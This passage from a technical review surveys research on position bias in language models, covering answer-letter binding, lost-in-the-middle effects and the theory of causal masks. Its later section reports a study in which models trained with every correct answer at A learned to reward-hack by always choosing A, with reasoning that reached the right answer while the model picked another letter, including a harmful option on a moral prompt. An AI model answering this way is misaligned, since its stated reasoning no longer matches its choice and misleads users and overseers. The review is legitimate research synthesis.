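*Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) describes similar heads that select a label by the meaning of its option instead of by order. The two accounts are compatible if the meaning determines which slot the query matches. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found that the attention of such heads in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that also takes images, varied with the set of symbols used as labels.

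Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, looked for the same process in three open model families. In Olmo 7B Instruct, from the Allen Institute for AI, patching at the last token identified layer 24 and one attention head within it. When they copied that layer's output from a prompt with the correct answer in another slot, the model chose a different letter. Attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 then raised the logit of the chosen letter above those of the other letters.

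With the unusual labels Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the list. It switched to the right symbols only at layer 29. That layer also mattered most when the two prompts had different labels but kept the correct answer in the same slot. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the slot and layer 29 the symbol in that slot. Wong and colleagues later gave a similar account.

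Models have to learn to turn a chosen option into a letter. An earlier base version of Olmo 7B improved from near-chance accuracy to almost 100% on a colour-copying task between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, although some of those checkpoints still did poorly on harder questions.

### Three ways to retrieve an item

Finding the letter that goes with Mercury is one case of a more general task, retrieving one of several things that a prompt has tied together. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied it with short lists of facts. One prompt states in four clauses that Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and then asks what Tim loves. A model could find the answer in three ways:

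- Positional retrieval works out that Tim is in the fourth clause and fetches the item from the fourth clause.
- Lexical retrieval fetches whatever goes with the word "Tim".
- Reflexive retrieval follows a pointer to the word "tea" itself, which an earlier step has set up.

All three signals normally lead to "tea". To tell them apart, the researchers copied the vector at the last token of a second prompt into the first. In the second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. In the first prompt, a copied positional signal ("second clause") leads to "jam", a lexical one ("Ann") leads to "ale", and a reflexive one leads to "pie".

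The nine models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, used a mixture of the three mechanisms. In Gemma 2 2B with 20 clauses, the positional signal almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of the outputs. Many of the other outputs were clauses near the one it pointed to, so the signal was still present but imprecise. By combining all three mechanisms, the researchers could predict the model's output probabilities with a similarity of about 0.95 out of 1. An exact positional pointer alone reached 0.44, worse than treating all the clauses as equally likely.

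The positional signal was blurrier in lists with more clauses, and filler text between the clauses blurred it further. With 10,000 tokens of filler, it almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first clause.

When the positional signal is blurred, word order determines which of the other two mechanisms the models use. If the item to retrieve comes last in its clause, they rely mostly on lexical retrieval. If it comes first, the causal mask prevents its vector from including information about its partner, and the models rely on the reflexive pointer. The label comes first in "(B) Mercury", so by this reasoning models should rely on the reflexive pointer wherever the positional signal is blurred in a long lettered list.

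A list of four options is short enough for positional retrieval to work well, but the lists of 160 candidates that Lin and colleagues used are too long. On those lists, an imprecise pointer would mostly select a neighbour of the right candidate. That error alone does not explain why their models favoured early candidates, so there must be some further bias towards the front of the list.

### Where a preference can enter

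A model can prefer a letter because part of its network promotes that letter regardless of the options' content. Lieberum and colleagues found heads in Chinchilla that attend mostly to one fixed letter, and Wiegreffe and colleagues found an early preference for A at layer 20 of Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, examined a much stronger case in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model family. They used five sets of test questions in which A was never correct. GPT-2 Large still chose A in 97.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the set, and GPT-2 Small in 32% to 63%. The preference persisted when the options were random strings of characters.

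Much of the bias came from feed-forward layers near the end of the network. Each of these layers holds many fixed value vectors and adds them to the residual stream in proportions that depend on the input. Li and Gao converted value vectors into scores over the vocabulary to see which tokens each one promotes. One vector in layer 34 of GPT-2 Large contributed to the bias in all five sets and promotes "A", "An" and "Aires". Another, in GPT-2 Medium, promotes "a", "an" and "another". These vectors seem to reflect ordinary English text, where such words are common.

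Li and Gao then edited these vectors, subtracting the direction that produces A and adding eight times the direction for "B/C/D/E". After an edit to one vector, GPT-2 Large scored 96.7% on difficult science questions. The paper uses "B/C/D/E" to stand for the correct letter, so the edit apparently supplied the answer, and the score doesn't measure what the model knows. It does show that a single late vector can control which letter the model outputs. Swapping a head's attention to A with its attention to the correct letter worked less reliably, giving GPT-2 Medium 92% accuracy on one set and under 2% on another.

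A was also the first option in every prompt. The vectors clearly promote a letter, but either the letter A or the first slot could be activating them. Repeating the analysis with A in third place would help to tell which.

A preference for a slot can enter earlier. If the network scores Mercury highest but its pointer points to the first option, the model can answer A even when symbol binding works perfectly. When the letters are shuffled, this error stays with the slot, while a late push towards A follows the letter. The scoring may also be uneven. In both models that Wong and colleagues studied, the vector at the first label differed from the others, perhaps because there is no earlier option to compare it with. They did not test whether this difference affects the model's choices.

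The behavioural evidence also suggests more than one source. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* reports that dividing out a model's prior over the letters made its changing answers less skewed towards the favoured letters, but the answers changed almost as often. A late push towards one letter would explain the skew, but the remaining changes would need another cause, such as uncertainty about which content to choose. As with PriDe, part of the prior could still be a preference for a slot.

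### Choosing the slot before writing the options

A model writing a multiple-choice question could choose the position of the correct answer before it writes any options. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions* tested this with probes on the text of the question, before the first option. The probes predicted the correct answer's position better than both random guessing and always naming the most common position. In most models, they did best on the later tokens of the question.

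This does not necessarily mean that the model had a plan. Under the ordinary prompt, Llama-3.2-3B placed its correct answers very unevenly in history questions and fairly evenly in biology questions. If some of that difference remained under the probe prompt, which asked for a balanced spread, a probe could do better than chance partly by recognizing the subject.

The steering experiment is stronger evidence. The researchers took the average vector for questions whose answer ended up in second place, subtracted the average for those whose answer ended up in first place, and added a multiple of the difference while Llama-3.2-3B was writing. They tested this on 200 questions whose correct answer would otherwise have been A. Adding the vector at the second-to-last token of the question, in layer 13, moved the answer to B in 22.2% of cases. Random vectors of the same length did so in 8–10%, so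 more than a third of the effect could come from disturbing the model in any direction.

Steering sometimes changed the question as well as the answer's position. In one example, the question about the study of organisms and their environment stayed the same, and "Ecology" moved from first place to second. In another, a question about the world's largest desert, with the Sahara listed first, became a question about the largest continent, with Asia listed second. The direction affects where the answer goes, but the model does not seem to store that position separately from the text it is about to write.

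### A slot code in a correct answer

Signals that predict a model's mistakes often depend on the answer letters and the order of the options. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) studied two Gemma 3 models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's vector into a small number of active features from a large dictionary. They ranked each feature by how much it depended on the correct letter, the prompt format, the order of the options, and the topic or wording, and rejected any feature in the top fifth on any of these.

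The test rejected 95.5% of the features that an earlier error-prediction method had selected. The test is strict, since four unrelated rankings would reject 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of features by chance, but 95.5% is far higher. The features that the researchers' own selection kept influenced the answer more than random features did. But changing them seldom changed which option the model chose, and the direction of the effect was not stable when the options were reordered.

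Finding "second option" in a model's vectors is not evidence of a position shortcut, because models also use a slot code when they answer correctly. *MIB* kept only prompts that the model got right, and its experiments could still find and change the winning slot in the model's vectors. Similarly, a mouse that reaches the cheese needs some representation of where the cheese is.

Evidence about whether a model answers by content or by position has to come from what determines the code. If Mercury moves from the second slot to the fourth and Earth takes the second, the code should change from second to fourth in a model that answers by content, but would stay at second in a model that uses a position shortcut.

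## How the position of text in a long context affects its use

Language models have often used a fact better when it was at the start or end of a long prompt than when it was in the middle. This effect occurs even without lettered options or a list of answers. Part of it appears in untrained networks, so it can't all be a learned preference.

### From a deep dip to a shallow one

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each question came with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Only one passage contained the answer, and the researchers varied its position in the list. Accuracy was usually highest when that passage was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo could drop by more than 20%. With 20 or 30 passages, its lowest scores were below the 56.1%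 it reached with no passages.

The dip is now much shallower. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran a similar test with 20 documents and put the answer in the 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th. They used 500 questions in each of four languages. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst positions with reasoning turned off.

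| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most models still did better with the answer near the start or end. But a gap of 2.1 points is only about ten questions out of 500, and chance alone will produce some gap between the best and worst of five positions. The results are also only roughly comparable with those from 2023. Liu and colleagues filled the prompt with the passages a search system ranked most relevant among those without the answer, whereas Li and colleagues drew the other documents at random, which probably makes the right one easier to spot.

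The scores of DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro varied less with text position when the models wrote out long reasoning before answering. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which V3.2 did better with reasoning. Without reasoning, the model failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38.4% of these cases and did not cite the most relevant document in 27.7%. These errors help explain why reasoning raised the score, but not why the score depended on position without it.

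Prompt length can change how well models use text at each position. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally used the most recent text best. On long inputs, they often did better with a fact in the middle than at the start. An explanation therefore has to account for an advantage at each end of the prompt, and for why their relative strength can vary.

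### Why a causal mask favours early text

The causal mask hides only later text, so the last token can attend to the whole prompt even in a single layer. The advantage of early text comes from stacking layers.

If each token in a three-token prompt divides its attention equally among itself and any tokens before it, the last token's vector after one layer is an equal mix of all three tokens. The second token's vector is half the first token and half the second, and the first token's vector still contains only itself. In the next layer, the last token averages these three vectors. The first token is present in all three, the second in two and the third in only one, so the first token's share rises from one third to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3, or 61.1%.

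| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 78.7% | 17.6% | 3.7% |

Real attention is unequal, but *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* proves that this does not prevent the drift. The theorem covers networks that consist only of attention layers with bounded weights. Let P_t(j) be the share of a token's vector that comes from input token j after t layers. Then

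P_t(1) → 1 as t → ∞, and P_t(j) ≤ C(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t for j > 1,

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The share of every token except the first shrinks towards zero as layers accumulate, and the bound falls faster for later tokens. The reason lies in softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. It never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero, so every later token keeps taking in some of the first. Limiting each token to a window of recent text slows the drift but does not stop it.

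Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived an exact formula for equal attention in a very long prompt. Let x be a token's place as a fraction of the prompt, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. After H layers, its influence on the last token is

(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

where 1 is the value that every token would have if influence were even. With one layer, the formula gives 1 everywhere. With two layers, influence from x reaches the end through some token at y, which lies between x and 1 and gives x a weight proportional to 1/y. Adding up 1/y from x to 1 gives ln(1/x).

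| Layers | x = 0.1 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 2.65 | 0.24 | 0.006 |

The first tenth of the prompt has 33% of the total influence with two layers and 60% with three.

### What favours recent text

The calculation so far assumes that each layer replaces every vector. In real transformers, residual connections add each layer's output to its input, so the last token keeps part of its own content. If each of two layers keeps half of the old vector and takes the other half from attention, the shares of the first, middle and last tokens become 32%, 24% and 44%, and the middle token now has the smallest share.

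In Chowdhury's formula, residual connections add a spike of size (1 − α)^H at the last token, where α is the share that each layer takes from attention. They also spread some influence over the rest of the prompt. To check this, Chowdhury measured how much a small change in each input vector affected the final vector in a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights. Influence was high at the start, low in the middle and high at the last token.

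This spike covers only the last token, which in a question-answering prompt usually belongs to the question or to the cue for an answer. The spike alone therefore cannot explain why models use the last document well. Chowdhury found that after pretraining, the high influence extended over the final 10–15% of tokens.

Relative position encodings, which make attention depend on the distance between tokens, can also increase the influence of recent text. ALiBi, for example, lowers the attention score by a fixed amount m for each token of distance. This counteracts the causal mask's bias towards early text, and *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* calculates where the two effects balance. Without residual connections, influence after t layers peaks about t / (e^m − 1) tokens before the end of the prompt. With 24 layers, the peak is about 228 tokens from the end for m = 0.1 and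 37 for a stronger penalty of m = 0.5. Doubling the number of layers doubles this distance.

The more common rotary encoding, RoPE, rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position. It also weakens attention over distance, but more gently. In Chowdhury's untrained network, removing RoPE made almost no difference to the pattern of influence, because random queries and keys are equally likely to point in any direction, and rotating them doesn't change that. RoPE can therefore favour nearby text only after training has given the queries and keys some structure.

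### Why large models do not collapse onto the first token

Without residual connections, 24 layers of equal attention would give nearly all the influence to the first 1% of a long prompt. Large trained models do not behave this way. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) address this mismatch in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* by adding residual connections whose strength varies by layer.

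Let λ_t be the share that layer t takes from attention, with the remaining 1 − λ_t carried over unchanged. Under assumptions that keep the weights and position penalties bounded, all influence ends up on the first token if the sum λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + … grows without limit, but later tokens keep some influence if the sum is finite.

For example, suppose that successive layers take 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on of the last token's vector from attention and carry over the rest. The share carried over from the original vector shrinks to 3/4, then 2/3, then 5/8, but never falls below a half. If the layers take 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, that share shrinks towards zero.

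Real networks have a finite number of layers, so they never reach either limit. Herasimchyk and colleagues describe a balance of three factors in these networks. Each additional layer of masked attention shifts influence towards the start, while stronger residual connections and position encodings that favour nearby text shift it towards the end.

They estimated λ_t in ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and compared the predicted influence with measurements. They measured error as how far the influence would have to shift along the prompt for the two to match, as a fraction of the prompt's length. The average error over 30 combinations of model and text collection was 0.62 for the attention-only theory and 0.09 for the revised one. In a separate test, they changed the strength of attention in six models. The theory correctly predicted whether influence at the start and end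 would rise or fall in all 24 comparisons.

This is good evidence about how influence travels through a trained network, but it does not predict accuracy. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and finding facts to later work. Chowdhury also objects that they took their residual strengths from trained models, so the fit can't show how much of the pattern was there before training.

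### Taking document order out of the computation

If position enters through the mask and the position encoding, changing both should remove its effect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, did this with PINE, a method that changes how a trained model runs without training it further. It has two steps:

1. Documents can attend to one another in both directions. Within a document, each token still sees only earlier tokens, so word order is preserved.
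2. The model calculates how strongly each document attends to the others before position encoding is applied. It then gives new positions to the documents, with the most relevant ones closest to the document or token that is drawing on them.

Neither step uses the original order of the documents, and Wang and colleagues prove that the output is the same for every order.

PINE's effect on accuracy depended on the task. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two responses, PINE added 8 to 10 percentage points in most cases. Llama-3-70B's accuracy rose from 78.9% to 87.6%. On the whole benchmark, most models gained between 0.6 and 5.1 points and one lost 1.1. When Llama-3-70B answered questions from documents, its average accuracy rose by 1.2 points with 10 documents and fell by 2.0 with 20. PINE took about twice as long as a normal run when comparing two responses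 and about eight times as long with 20 documents.

Letting documents interact was important. An earlier method also removed order dependence, but it blocked attention between documents and gave them all the same positions. Llama-3-8B scored 56.5% on the RewardBench reasoning questions with that method and 73.4% with PINE.

Wang and colleagues attribute position bias to the mask and the position encoding. These are causes in the sense that a transformer has no other way to detect a document's position, but a learned preference for the first document would also depend on that information. PINE removes both built-in and learned preferences, so its success does not show which kind a model had.

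### Built in or learned from data

A bias present before training comes from the architecture. It can't be a location proxy, because no training has yet linked a location with reward. A trained model can have both a built-in bias and a location proxy, and we can't tell them apart by the shape of its curve.

In Chowdhury's measurements, the most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least influential one before training, and about 1,000 times afterward. Chowdhury concludes that ordinary pretraining does not overcome the architecture's positional bias. The tenfold increase could also come from training text in which the beginning and end matter most.

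Separating the two sources requires comparisons between networks:

| Comparison | If the bias is built in | If the data taught it |
|---|---|---|
| An untrained copy | It is already there | It is absent |
| Training with the answer equally often in every place | It tends to remain | It fades |
| Training with the answer at the other end | It resists the change | It reverses |
| Another architecture with the same data | It may change | It tends to remain |

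Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained models from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order, which made every position equally important. GPT-2 and Llama models still tended to begin with the first nouns, as did a recurrent network, which also processes the list in one direction. T5, whose encoder sees the whole list at once, began anywhere. Since the data did not favour the start, the difference suggests that the models learned this preference because they process the list in one direction.

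The advantage at the end came from a different task, repeating only the last one to seven nouns. Models trained on this task favoured the end, as their training data did. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks had the familiar dip in the middle.

Salvatore and colleagues then disrupted the layers containing attention sinks, which are initial tokens that attract heavy attention whatever their content. This removed the advantage for nouns at the start but hardly affected recall of the last few, so recall at the two ends seems to depend on partly separate mechanisms.

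*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* trained small networks to find a matching item among eight. When the match was equally likely to be in any position, the networks favoured early items, and more layers strengthened this preference. When the match was always either first or last, networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends, while networks with a causal mask but no position encoding learned to favour only the start. The architecture therefore also affects which location proxies a network can learn.

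The most direct evidence that training data can set the direction of position bias comes from dense retrievers, which turn questions and documents into vectors and rank the documents by similarity. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) took eight pretrained models with different masks and position encodings. They trained four versions of each, with the relevant text always at the beginning, always in the middle, always at the end, or equally often in all three positions.

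All eight models came to favour the position they had trained on. These are the ranking scores for Qwen3-0.6B, where 1 is perfect:

| Relevant text in training | Relevant text early in the test | Relevant text late in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Always at the beginning | 0.672 | 0.407 |
| Always at the end | 0.415 | 0.702 |

The last third of a document contributed most to Qwen3's document vector until training on early text reversed that. Balanced training reduced sensitivity to position by 56–87% compared with the most sensitive one-sided version.

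Yu and colleagues also rearranged the segments of documents and found that the preference followed position rather than the content that had usually appeared there. When they removed the position encoding from BERT, one-sided training no longer produced a preference for either end, but the model could still retrieve documents. The preference therefore depended on position encoding, and the training data determined which position the model favoured.

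This resembles the case of the mouse and its corner. The link between position and reward can also arise without a researcher creating it. In MS MARCO, a common training set for retrievers, most relevant passages are near the start of documents. A test with the same imbalance can hide the problem. On FEVER, where the evidence is also mostly early, the retrievers trained on early text averaged 0.491, while the balanced ones averaged 0.357. These models were small, with at most 1.1 billion parameters, and they ranked documents instead of writing answers, so the result may not fully apply to large chatbots.

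Outside researchers can rarely retrain a finished chatbot from the start with different data, but they can sometimes train it further. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) did this with Mistral 7B, using questions whose answers lay in short segments of contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The resulting model, FILM-7B, was much better at using information in the middle of a context. This does not show that Mistral had learned to neglect the middle from its original data, because further training can also counteract a bias built into the network.

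## What models learn when the right answer is always in the same place

Yu and colleagues made retrievers favour the start or the end of a document by choosing where the relevant text lay in training. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) reports a similar experiment on question-answering models, which were rewarded for solving maths problems whose correct option was always A. In this position-confounded training, position predicts reward perfectly, as the corner did for the mouse when the cheese was always there.

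### Maths questions with every answer at A

The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that normally ask for a number. GPT-4.1-mini wrote three wrong answers for each, based on common mistakes in procedure. After filtering, Mishra and colleagues had 1,266 training questions with four options. In one version of the training set, the correct option was always A. A control version had the same questions and options, but the correct option was shuffled among A, B, C and D. The test set was 135 other questions with shuffled answers.

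The researchers used three random seeds to train ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same question. GRPO makes answers with above-average reward more likely and the others less likely.

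Suppose a model answers a question eight times and chooses A, the correct option, in five of them. If a correct choice earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.625. Training then makes the five correct answers more likely, in proportion to the 0.375 by which they exceed the average, and the other three less likely, in proportion to the 0.625 by which they fall short. An answer that works the problem out is strengthened as much as one that just names A. If all eight answers choose A, they all earn the average reward, and the question has no further effect on which option the model chooses.

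The models earned reward for the correct option and for the required format, but nothing for the quality of their reasoning. Training had three stages:

1. The model gave only a letter.
2. It gave a letter and then its reasoning.
3. It gave its reasoning and then a letter.

The main results come from the end of the third stage. But in the first two stages, the model had to choose a letter before writing any working. A small model can rarely solve a word problem in one step, so choosing A was by far the easiest way to earn reward. The models trained on shuffled answers went through the same three stages, but they couldn't rely on A being correct.

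### How far accuracy fell

After training on shuffled answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 67% of the test questions right and chose A 33% of the time. After training with every answer at A, it got about 26% right and chose A 99% of the time. Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%, and its rate of choosing A rose from 26% to 94%.

These scores are about as high as a model can get when it chooses one letter so often. If the answer is at A in a quarter of the test questions, a model that chooses A 94% of the time can get at most 31% of the test right, made up of the 25% where the answer is A and the 6% where it chooses another letter. So when Llama 3.1-8B chose another letter, it was probably nearly always right. Its low score mostly measures how often it chose A and gives little information about its maths.

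The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy and seldom defaulted to A. Size alone can't explain this, because Llama 3.1-8B is larger than all but one of the Qwen models. A possible reason is that under GRPO, a model that already answers nearly every training question correctly gets the same reward for all its answers, so training has little to strengthen. If the larger Qwen models could often pick the right letter without working through the question, they would have had less to gain from the shortcut in the first stage. Mishra and colleagues do not examine this idea, but comparing the original models' accuracy on letter-only answers would test it.

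The preference for A emerged during training and did not come from the original models. How early it appeared varied between models and between seeds of the same model.

No training example contained an error, so someone checking the labels one at a time would have found nothing wrong. Counting how often each letter was the correct answer would have exposed the problem at once, but that kind of check works only for features someone thinks to count.

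### Right working, wrong letter

One test question gives the prices of three juice boxes. Box A costs $4, box B costs $5 more than A, and box C costs $7 more than A. The question is how much more C costs than B, and answer options A to D are 3, 4, 1 and 2. A Qwen2.5-3B model trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A calculated that B costs $9 and C costs $11, subtracted to get $2, which is option D, and then answered A.

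Mishra and colleagues call it reasoning–answer decoupling when the written reasoning reaches the right answer but the model selects a different option. They measured it first with a numeric check that compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct one. They also used GPT-4.1-mini as a judge to compare the reasoning with a verified solution. The table gives the share of all test answers that each method counted as decoupled, for five of the ten models.

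| Model | Shuffled training, numeric check | Shuffled training, judge | Always A, numeric check | Always A, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% | 11.4% | 28.6% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 5.7% | 19.3% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.7% | 31.1% | 9.9% | 26.9% |

A model that always chooses A is still right on about a quarter of the questions, so its decoupling rate can't exceed about 75%. By the judge's count, Qwen2.5-3B came close to that limit. It had kept almost all of its ability to solve the problems.

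The two methods give different estimates of the effect's size, though. For Qwen2.5-3B, the increase over shuffled training is 19 percentage points by the numeric check and 60 by the judge. The numeric check misses any case in which the working reaches the right number and then mentions another. The judge seems to overcount decoupling in weak models. It counted 31.1% of Gemma 3 1B's answers as decoupled after shuffled training, compared with 5.7% by the numeric check. Decoupling rose sharply by both measures in the two middle-sized Qwen models and in Llama 3.1-8B, and the true rates probably lie between the two counts.

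Mishra and colleagues describe such a model as one that solves the task and overrides its own answer. The model may also have kept its arithmetic but stopped matching the result to a letter. Its working on the juice boxes stops at $2, without identifying 2 as option D. Matching the number to its letter takes symbol binding, and the biased training never rewarded that step, because A was correct whatever the number was. Once a model always chose A, right and wrong working earned the same reward, so training did not push the model to change its arithmetic.

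The three training stages may have contributed to this split, because the models first learned to give a letter with no working and only later learned to write working before it. Training in the final format from the start would show how much of the split depends on that order.

### Beyond the maths questions

The preference carried over to questions on other subjects. Mishra and colleagues gave the models 50 questions from MMLU, ten each on biology, chemistry, computer science, formal logic and management. On average, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A for 27% of them after shuffled training and 77% after biased training. In one run of Qwen2.5-3B, the share rose from 34% to 82%, and in one biased run of Llama 3.2-3B it reached 74%. Fifty questions are too few to measure small effects, but a 50-point shift is 25 questions, far more than chance would produce.

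The researchers also tried a prompt with a moral choice, which asked for help choosing between a career killing people for money and one doing honest work. They sampled 50 responses from each model with the harmful option at A and 50 with it at B. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B and the version trained on shuffled answers each chose the harmful option 4% of the time when it was at A and never when it was at B. The version trained with every correct answer at A chose it 84% of the time when it was at A and never when it was at B.

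The model had therefore not come to prefer the harmful content. In one response it chose killing for money, then called this "extremely dangerous and morally reprehensible". The choice came before the reasons, so the reasons could not have affected it.

The test used only one prompt, and the effect was large only in Qwen2.5-3B, which rose from 4% to 26%. Most of the larger Qwen and Llama models stayed near zero. Fifty responses to the same prompt show how consistently a model answers it, but they are weak evidence of how the model would answer other prompts.

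The first option was labeled A in every test in the study, so the models may have learned to choose either the letter A or the first option. Shuffling the letters would show which, without any new training.

### Retraining on shuffled answers

Mishra and colleagues then trained the biased models for another 200 steps with the same reward but shuffled answers. In Qwen2.5-3B, decoupling fell to zero by the numeric check and to 0.7% by the judge. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was still 17.8% by the numeric check and 25.4% by the judge, with large differences between seeds.

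The retrained models recovered less on questions other than maths. Two of the retrained Qwen2.5-1.5B runs chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions, compared with 72–80% for this model's runs before retraining. The difference is only two to six questions, but there is no sign that the preference had weakened. Two retrained runs of Llama 3.2-3B still chose A on 76% and 72%. On the career prompt, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful option 70% of the time when that option was at A, compared with 84% before. Testing a retrained model only on the kind of question used to retrain it could therefore miss a remaining preference for A.

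GRPO itself may make a strong preference hard to remove. If a model chooses A in every one of its answers to a question, all of them are right or all are wrong. No answer beats the average, so the model can't learn from that question to choose differently. With eight answers per question, a model that chooses A 90% of the time will choose another letter at least once on 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57% of questions. At 99%, the figure is only 8%, so a stronger preference would get less correction. Mishra and colleagues do not test this explanation.

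Supervised training does not have this problem, because each example supplies the correct letter even if the model would never have chosen it. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) trained models this way on questions from the American bar exam. Llama 2's initial preference for C and Llama 3's for D both shrank with training, and Llama 2's had almost gone after 75 to 125 samples. These preferences came from earlier training and were probably much weaker than a habit of choosing A 99% of the time, so the comparison only suggests that the training method matters.

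### When position predicts the answer only some of the time

Real training data will seldom have every correct answer at A. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to make the failure much rarer, and the corner maze needed about 10%. No published study appears to have trained a language model through reinforcement learning with, say, 70%, 90% or 98% of the correct answers at A to find the corresponding figure for answer letters. Mishra and colleagues tested only the two extremes and warn that weaker confounds may behave differently.

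The closest experiment used a formatting instruction as the cue instead of answer position. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 maths questions, which call for running code. They added an irrelevant instruction about answer format to the factual questions. The model came to associate the instruction with searching, and when the researchers added it to a maths question, the model often searched the web. They then weakened the link by varying what share of the training examples containing the instruction went with search. The table shows how much the instruction raised the rate of searching on two sets of maths questions.

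| Share of cued examples that went with search | DeepMath, change in search rate (points) | GSM8K, change in search rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The effect vanished once the share of counterexamples reached somewhere between 20% and 30%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the sharp drop could occur at a different percentage with another seed. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the threshold applies to other cues.

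They also found that the model learned the shortcut only for a tool it had learned to use well. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, and cues for searching came to trigger searches. Accuracy on the maths questions barely changed, and cues for running code had little effect. This seems to conflict with the results of Mishra and colleagues, in which some of the most capable models were the most resistant. But a cue can trigger a search only if the model has learned to search, while choosing A takes no skill. Competence may therefore be necessary for learning to search on cue, yet protect against learning to always choose A.

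*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) also varied the strength of a shortcut from 50% to 100%, but its cues were an opinion about a maths solution and a person's gender.

Older experiments on position itself concern where the answer appears in a passage. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) worked with BERT, a 2018 Google model that answers a question by marking a span of words in a passage. They trained it on the 28,263 questions in the SQuAD dataset whose answers lay in the first sentence. The model scored 85.8 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer on test questions whose answers were also in the first sentence, and 12.1 on the rest. It scored 37.5 over the whole test set, compared with 85.1 for a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen questions.

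Two changes to the training passages kept BERT from learning the shortcut. Cutting every passage down to its first sentence raised the overall score to 81.2. The answer was still always in the first sentence, but with no other sentences to ignore, a rule of looking there no longer helped. Shuffling the sentences instead raised the score to 81.9.

Ko and colleagues also avoided the shortcut without changing the confounded passages. During training, they added a fixed bias towards the first sentence to the model's own predictions, with a weight the model could adjust. The bias already accounted for whatever position could predict, so the model had to learn the rest. They removed the bias for the test. The score on answers outside the first sentence rose from 12.1 to 79.8. A model can therefore learn to use content even from data in which position always predicts the answer's sentence, but the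 researchers had to know which position to compensate for.

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, varied the share of counterexamples to the same first-sentence shortcut, again with BERT and SQuAD. The model scored equally well on questions with answers inside and outside the first sentence only when 70% of its 5,000 training questions had answers outside it. That is close to the natural share in SQuAD, about 68%. Equal scores are a much stricter standard than a large reduction in failures, so the 70% can't be compared directly with the 2% in CoinRun.

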